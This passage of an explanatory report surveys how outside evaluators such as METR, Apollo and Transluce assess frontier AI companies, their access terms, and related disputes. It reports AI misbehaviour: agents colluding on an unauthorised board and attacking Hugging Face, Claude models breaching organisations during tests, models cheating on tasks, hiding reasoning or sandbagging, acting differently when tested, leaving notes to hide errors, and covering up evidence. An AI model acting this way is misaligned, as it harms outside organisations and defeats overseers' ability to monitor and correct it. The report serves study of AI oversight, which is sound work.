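| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The ranking is more informative than the letter grades, which depend on how strict the panel chose to be. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published safety frameworks, but each received a D− in that category because the panel gave them some credit for Chinese regulation. Anthropic ranked first in both the index and the study by Stelling and colleagues, but the two studies drew on some of the same documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

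The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. When the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, OpenAI had the best marks of any company for assessing risk, partly because of its broad range of tests. Those marks predate July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

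## What external reviewers of AI models have seen and found

Studies that score safety frameworks rely mostly on what companies have written about themselves. A few outside organisations have seen more, on terms each company agreed to. Some test a model shortly before its release, while others read a company's risk report and judge whether its argument is sound. In the most ambitious reviews, the reviewers gather evidence inside the company and reach their own conclusions.

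METR has done all of these, so its work makes up much of the public record. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it run them without paying the full cost. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that these benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

### Testing a model just before its release

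OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers in biology and cybersecurity received models with and without safeguards, so they could see what a model was able to do when it didn't refuse. Some testers could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose.

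METR used this access when it tested GPT-5 in 2025. It had an AI system read through GPT-5's reasoning, which exposed many cases of cheating on the tasks and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not hiding its abilities. OpenAI then answered an "assurance checklist" about things METR could not observe itself. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers increased its confidence in the results, though it was relying on OpenAI's word for them.

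Testers often have very little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, narrowed its assessment to fit, and then got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. By comparison, the FDA allows six months to review even a priority drug.

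OpenAI also has a say in what testers publish. Excerpts from its contracts show that testers must submit publications for written approval and treat an unreleased model's outputs as confidential. OpenAI says it checks the publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay every assessor and never makes the payment depend on the result. But it chooses whom to invite next time, which gives assessors an incentive to please it. Random assignment removed that incentive for pollution auditors in Gujarat.

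Outside reviewers changed OpenAI's work on gpt-oss before its release by reviewing the company's method instead of running the tests. OpenAI planned to publish the model's weights and wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it, so it retrained the model to be as harmful as possible and measured the result. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI shared its methods and results with METR and other reviewers over several weeks. It changed the final experiment in response, and published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected the rest. The review was worthwhile because published weights cannot be recalled.

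The model that outsiders test may also differ from the one customers get. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's statement that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. That difference is on the safe side, but a late change that made the model more capable would not be, as when Boeing gave MCAS more power after assessing it.

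Even with a suitable model, testers may not get a dependable answer. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR published a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not regard its time-horizon figures for that model as robust, according to its *Updates*. A month earlier, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If OpenAI had promised to stop at a particular time horizon, these tests could not have settled whether the model had reached it.

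Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate such models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to conclude much about other settings from test results. He still thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat to pursue any very long-term goal.

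### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models too. Both are public bodies, so their income doesn't come from developers, but they rely on developers for early access. OpenAI lists its work with them separately from its contracts with private assessors.

External reviewers have found faults that developers fixed before release, but their findings may be published only afterward. The British institute's report on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, for example, appeared in late September 2026, after OpenAI had launched the model. A developer can act on a private warning before launch, but customers and potential victims cannot. Without a dated record, they also cannot tell whether the developer had the warning in time.

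### Checking Anthropic's own argument

When a company writes a risk report, a reviewer can skip most of the testing and look for gaps in the reasoning. Anthropic first tried this in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that models already in use would sabotage something on their own initiative and so contribute to a later catastrophe. It rated the risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR.

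METR has since published four more reviews of Anthropic's reports.

| Date of METR's review | Subject | What METR saw | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The unredacted report, an internal review, sample test data and staff's answers | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other internal material | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
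| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February risk report | The report and some non-public material | Agreed, but not because of the report's evidence |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August risk report | The internal report only | Agreed that the risk was low, but questioned the method |
| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August risk report | The private report and extensive internal data | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might have crossed a warning threshold |

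The first review improved the report before it was published. An earlier draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. METR also compared the report's redacted and unredacted versions, which readers could not do, and judged that the redactions were small, justified and accurately marked in the public version.

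METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning or hide what it had done on complex tasks. METR thought a model might be able to act on a bad goal without writing it down, so its written reasoning could look innocent. METR considered this unlikely for Opus 4, a fairly limited model, and lowered its confidence only slightly.

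Some of METR's smaller objections were about what counts as evidence that a model is weak. Anthropic had treated the ease of tricking Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign that it couldn't carry out a complicated plan. METR replied that the two have little to do with each other. Anthropic also doubted that a scheming model would pretend to be less capable, since people would then give it less to do. METR thought such a model might do so anyway, to mislead researchers while it waited for a better opportunity.

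By March 2026 METR was more worried about the tests themselves. It suspected that Opus 4.6 might behave better when it recognised an evaluation, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer advising on the release would not have had that evidence, so the March verdict is weaker evidence than it seems that an outsider could have cleared the model beforehand.

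METR's May review was the harshest. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR found the survey's sample too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if Anthropic's report had been the only evidence. It agreed because its own tests supported it, as did the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field.

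METR also objected that the report looked only for full automation. AI might greatly speed up research long before it could replace the researchers. Six months later METR concluded that this was happening at Anthropic.

The October 2026 review was quicker. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight", and they based it solely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part, but it did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarizes that the reviewers questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

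Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among that section's limitations that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes a review of the section by Claude, which may help catch errors but is hardly independent. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

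METR's reviews covered only two of the four kinds of risk in the August report. One of the other two was help with known chemical and biological weapons. According to the same commentary, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for that risk, which it had previously overlooked. A reviewer who reads only the section on automated research is unlikely to find such a fault.

### Private and public wording

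The fifth review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. METR's most consequential disagreement was over the company's early warning threshold, which METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that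 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording may have been Anthropic's honest best guess, but the possibility that the figure exceeds two matters as much, because under Anthropic's policy models can count as "highly capable" if automated research has *plausibly* doubled the pace of AI progress. Outsiders learned of this possibility because METR had read both versions and could write about the difference.

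### Assessing four companies at once

A reviewer of someone else's report starts from the questions its authors chose. In late 2025, METR (2025) set out a plan to assess whole companies at regular intervals and ask its own questions instead. It tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

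The subject was "rogue deployment", meaning a group of AI agents that keep running without anyone's knowledge or permission. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs, as well as answer questions. Each company gave METR private information about how staff used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning.

METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity: what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. On the last question, METR reports that employees who spent three weeks testing the monitoring of agents at Anthropic, and later at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood, found several new weaknesses at each company.

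METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents could not have made those deployments highly robust against attempts to shut them down, but METR expected their potential robustness to increase substantially within months.

The rules gave METR more freedom than before. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts could appear in the joint report, but no company could veto the joint report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor corrections and additions in response.

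But a company could also withdraw silently before it had approved the use of its information. One that disliked its private report could have done so without readers ever knowing. If only companies with tolerable results stayed, the published findings would be too favourable. METR wrote that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

METR also disclosed that it marked a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It said it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided making striking comparisons between the companies. A customer or regulator therefore cannot learn from the report which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards. The Federal Reserve also keeps bank ratings confidential, but its examiners can see them and act on them.

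### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The investigation included three models that the company had trained since the summer and not yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives its length as 11 weeks.

Anthropic gave METR the deepest access METR has described. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list, which includes test scores for internal models, training data on efficiency and computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers who specialised in the question met METR frequently. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

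METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The strongest evidence was benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed most of the present acceleration to AI, which human researchers used mainly as an assistant.

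In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model gave a much higher estimate, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Both figures could be right, since a researcher may write code 12 times faster and still wait just as long for experiments to finish. But people are also poor judges of how much a tool helps them, as METR had argued when it criticised Anthropic's survey in May.

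METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but this is the least certain of its main findings. METR changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and warned that it might be missing an important one.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic cut most of the reasoning, so outsiders can't examine it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that its findings depended on the missing material.

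Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was describing. The second reason is a good one and would apply even if Anthropic faced no commercial competition, but it doesn't explain why a government body or a second evaluator could not see the full report in confidence.

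A few days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz disputed this, citing METR's estimate. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had also written that the threshold already appeared to have been crossed. The comparison is inexact because the 1.9 figure was for a newer internal model than the one behind Mythos 5.2, though Mowshowitz thought the two were close in ability. Anthropic did not have to answer METR, whereas the Energy Secretary must publicly accept or reject recommendations from the nuclear safety board. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

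### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

Reviewers can also reconstruct an incident, as the shuttle inquiries did. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) on 26 August, and its *Featured Research* page classes the work as a partnership. OpenAI had been running about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test and believed they were isolated from one another. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined an attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

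An investigator can fairly easily count the agents from logs. Establishing their purpose is harder, because the investigator has to infer it from what they wrote and did, and METR argued in 2025 that a model's written reasoning may leave out its goal. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were beginning to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. An investigator who arrives six weeks after an attack will need records that the agents could not have altered.

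### When the test causes the harm

The Hugging Face attack began in one of OpenAI's own tests, but tests built by outside evaluators have caused harm too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests built by one evaluation partner. The partner told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard in such tests because the tester wants to measure their full ability.

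The consequences extended beyond the organisations that Claude entered. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems.

Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, which dated from January, and found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Preparing for an outside review had therefore improved the company's own search. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found nothing else as serious, although Claude was judging Claude's behaviour and could have overlooked actions it does not recognise as wrong.

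The configuration error explains how Claude reached the internet, but not everything it did there. According to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic at first told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later backed away from that claim. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

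A test by the UK AI Security Institute supports the broader explanation. The institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a mistaken connection could not have been the cause.

External testers need checking too. Someone should confirm that a test environment is sealed before an unsafeguarded model goes into it, and the company supplying the model has a strong reason to insist on this. Testers' ordinary computer security also matters. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached sensitive information.

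### Why a review before public release may be too late

In January 2025, METR's post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing before public release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk, because a model can already do harm while only the company's staff are using it.

Anthropic's training schedule shows how long the gap between training and release can be. According to The Indian Express, the company finished training its three newest internal models in July, August–September and September–October. Mythos 5.2, a variant of the second model, did not reach customers until November, when staff were already using a more capable model.

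A test in the last week before public release would still help protect customers, and for a model with published weights it may be the last chance to prevent harm. It does little about the risks of internal use, so METR wants companies assessed at regular intervals, regardless of what they are releasing. These assessments can also be late. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models in November, 16 weeks after the date it was assessing, and Anthropic had trained two newer models in the meantime. A reviewer who wanted to comment on each new model before employees start using it would need continuing access and advance notice from the company.

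## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In September 2026 the heads of two AI companies promised outsiders this kind of continuing access. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in an essay that developers bring external evaluators into their laboratories. On 12 September Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic's lead, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised the evaluators "employee-like access". This is a demanding standard because an employee who works on safety can usually search internal documents, read colleagues' messages and ask new questions without renegotiating a contract.

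Agreeing on the details was harder. Both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared that published findings would reveal trade secrets, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 14 October, METR published a proposal that asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Someone familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations.

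### Anthropic's terms for METR

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This may prove more useful than the computers, because a METR researcher who works among Anthropic's engineers has a better chance of hearing about a worrying test than the FAA had at Boeing.

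Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question them in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

News reports differ on how far Anthropic restricts METR's access to customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models (the design of their networks). According to the fuller Reuters report, these are off limits to METR. According to a shorter Reuters report, also carried by CNA, and to UA.News, Anthropic can redact them. The difference matters most for customer data, because if METR cannot see any, it cannot check for itself how often real users get past the models' safeguards and has to rely on Anthropic's count.

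It is also unclear how narrow the redactions will be in practice. METR began its heavily redacted 11-week study before Anthropic announced the October terms, so the study's redactions may not reflect them. But if "narrowly defined" redactions can still remove most of a report's evidence, METR's freedom to publish without approval will be much less useful to readers.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is creating three tiers of outside evaluators. First-tier evaluators investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. METR, so far the only evaluator in the highest tier, has publication rights similar to the second tier's but far more access.

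SecureBio is in the first tier. It has published a pilot review of an earlier risk report and is now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. An outside specialist is therefore examining the danger for which Anthropic had found a gap in its classifiers, but it cannot publish its findings unless Anthropic agrees. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

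Anthropic is also working on an arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. The arrangement would cover model evaluations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and checks on whether models behave as intended. Anthropic is in talks with Hugging Face too.

Starting new evaluators with limited access is reasonable, since Anthropic has to trust them with secrets. But Anthropic also decides which evaluators move to a higher access tier, so an evaluator that hopes to move up has a reason to be agreeable, much like an auditor who hopes for another contract.

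### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and each would examine a different part of OpenAI's work.

Apollo studies scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI checking four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Earlier findings give reason to doubt the first two. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left instructions advising its future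 versions to hide errors from users. Apollo and OpenAI had also shown that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

To check the claims, Apollo will see relevant code and data, the model's reasoning during training and the rewards it received. It can also query checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

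METR's assessment concerns OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

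Transluce will check OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any assessor's terms. Transluce's staff will have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, many transcripts from past training and tests, and documents that set out OpenAI's safety arguments. OpenAI will decide whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A longer assessment, planned for early 2027, would also cover how test results influence decisions to release a model.

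Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it learns. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks like contract work for OpenAI, which seems fair. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but an assessor that helps correct a training run is badly placed to judge independently whether the resulting model is safe.

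### Approved contacts and attested facts

Apollo's staff may have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, although they can suggest others. If an unapproved employee contacts them, they must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Someone who wants to report a fault without a manager finding out will probably not approach an assessor under these rules.

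None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. Employees use Slack to talk to one another, so an assessor who read the messages could learn which problems worried them before anyone wrote a formal report. Many of the dissents at NASA and Boeing are on record because investigators could read internal e-mails. Von Arx also thought only two of the organisations appeared free to talk to employees.

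A special rule applies to what Apollo learns in conversation. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents an assessor from publishing gossip as fact, but it also gives OpenAI a say over true claims that left no record.

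Apollo and Transluce both reach their own conclusions, though OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information. OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce can tell readers if the redactions significantly affected its conclusions.

Transluce cannot publish its findings at all when they concern models that OpenAI uses only internally. These models most need this kind of review because the public has no other way to learn about them. Under the agreement, however, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take a concern directly to the committee if OpenAI's executives do not resolve it. The committee can delay a release, so a warning from Transluce could reach people with that power without going through Altman.

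| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | Anthropic chooses the organisation | OpenAI chooses the organisations and, in many cases, approves each person |
| Who pays? | METR takes no payment; Anthropic supplies equipment, offices and use of its models | METR and Transluce take no payment; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing and equipment |
| What may they see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, with a few exclusions | Selected models, records and employees, with different terms for each assessor |
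| What may they publish? | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with narrow redactions that METR may dispute | Their own conclusions, with redactions; nothing from Transluce on internal-only models |
| Can they stop a release? | No | No, though Transluce can appeal to a committee that can delay one |

Anthropic's terms give outside evaluators more access and more freedom to publish, but OpenAI's agreement with Transluce gives them a clearer way to reach someone who could act on a warning.

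### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with assessors, it fired three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the company told him verbally it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said that it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

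Balesni also linked his dismissal to his contact with outside evaluators, writing that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The three researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang did not describe a similar conversation, but warned that remaining staff would now be afraid to work closely with outside safety groups.

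OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found all three violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns, and said they were forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private.

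Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from the public record, because OpenAI has not published its findings and the former employees have an obvious interest in defending their own version. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI kept METR as one of the four assessors it announced in November, but gave it a narrower assignment than METR had proposed.

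The dismissals could discourage employees from cooperating with assessors even if OpenAI was right about all three. An employee who answers an assessor's question has to guess which answers would count as a breach of trust, and could be fired for guessing wrong. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing rules for staff and assessors that state exactly which information employees may share and who decides in doubtful cases. A list of approved contacts removes some of the uncertainty, but only protects the people on it.

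### Objections to both programmes

The four organisations' access falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it has little reason to exaggerate the limits of an agreement it chose to sign. After the November announcement, Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni recalled that outside auditors were still bargaining for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He said he had asked colleagues why, when Altman had already promised much more, and nobody had a good answer.

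Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and gives each assessor different terms. Mowshowitz adds that none of the pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. METR, by contrast, can publish assessments of Anthropic's practices.

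OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI says it wrote its protocols with the assessors' input, to balance access against security and confidentiality. These are good reasons to start small, but OpenAI should have taken them into account when it promised employee-like access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company also linked the programme to the voluntary White House accord it signed in September.

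Mowshowitz still welcomed the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily and, he thought, chose credible partners. The pilots will look like a sensible first step if the planned follow-ups bring broader access. Transluce's early 2027 assessment will be one of the first chances to see whether they do.

Critics made a different complaint about Anthropic, that METR's team is too small. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with risk reviews, training records and incident reports, and to leave something important unread. In the same article, John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

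Krell is right that six people will read only a fraction of what Anthropic produces, but the same is true of resident inspectors at a nuclear plant. How METR chooses its sample may matter more than the sample's size. METR's staff could select incident reports or monitoring records at random, as with the rechecks in Gujarat, without telling Anthropic beforehand. That would give the company's risk teams a reason to be careful with every report and record, though it would not help much with a danger that isn't in any report.

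### Who pays the evaluators

METR, which refuses payment from developers for its assessments, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to 14 August 2026 (METR). It plans to spend the money on measuring what models can do on their own, tracking how far AI speeds up its own development, testing monitoring systems, assessing companies' risks and investigating incidents.

$71 million is a large sum for a non-profit, but the work could easily cost more. Suppose an embedded researcher costs $500,000 a year, including support staff and overheads. A team of 20 at each of four companies would cost $40 million a year, so the money would last about 21 months even if METR spent it on nothing else. The nuclear regulator has a steadier income because it charges compulsory fees.

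METR also accepts free access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for a model's use. It lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the providers. METR could buy tokens for a public model, but it cannot buy access to an unreleased one, so it depends on the companies more for access than for money. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could deny it access to the next model, and METR would lose the material that makes its work valuable to donors, journalists and governments.

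Outside evaluators can be as short of time and staff as they are of money. For the Hugging Face investigation, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research at first had two days at OpenAI's offices, and later visits brought the total to six. Each investigator would have had to read nearly 4,000 items a day to cover all of the agents' 70,000 messages and files in that time. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they called significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that these agents' results often left out key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

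Such an investigation may still be good enough to establish that hundreds of agents joined an attack, because a person can check the count against the logs. It is less reliable for ruling out other problems, since a person cannot easily notice what an AI assistant has left out. A permanent team would have more time to check its assistants' work, and it could learn the company's systems before an incident instead of while working through 70,000 messages.

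### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. METR's staff and bank examiners both work on site for long periods, see confidential records and can follow a problem as it develops. Both assess an organisation's risks and how it manages them.

The comparison with bank examiners fits less well on team size. METR's team at Anthropic is about a third the size of the Federal Reserve's teams for the largest banking companies in 2014. The examiners also had decades of practice and an agreed set of ratings, while METR is still working out how to measure some of the dangers it is looking for.

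The main difference is legal power. A bank cannot refuse an examiner, choose what the examiner may look into, or end the arrangement after a bad rating. If it ignores a warning, its regulator can compel it to act. METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. If the company refused METR a document, METR could publicly disclose the refusal. If the company ended the agreement, METR would lose its laptops, its office and its view of the next model.

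Regulators do not always use their legal powers, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank showed. METR also has an advantage over bank examiners, whose warnings are mostly confidential. It can publish a warning while the company is still deciding how to respond, and customers, investors or legislators can then press for an answer. The right to publish without approval is therefore especially important for an evaluator with no other power.

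METR's staff are as exposed to cultural capture as bank examiners, because they share an office and tools with Anthropic's researchers. The nuclear regulator rotates its resident inspectors to limit this risk. Rotation would be harder for METR, since few people outside the AI companies have the necessary skills and each new team would need time to learn Anthropic's systems. OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, a term that usually means a compulsory wait before someone takes a job with an organisation they have assessed.

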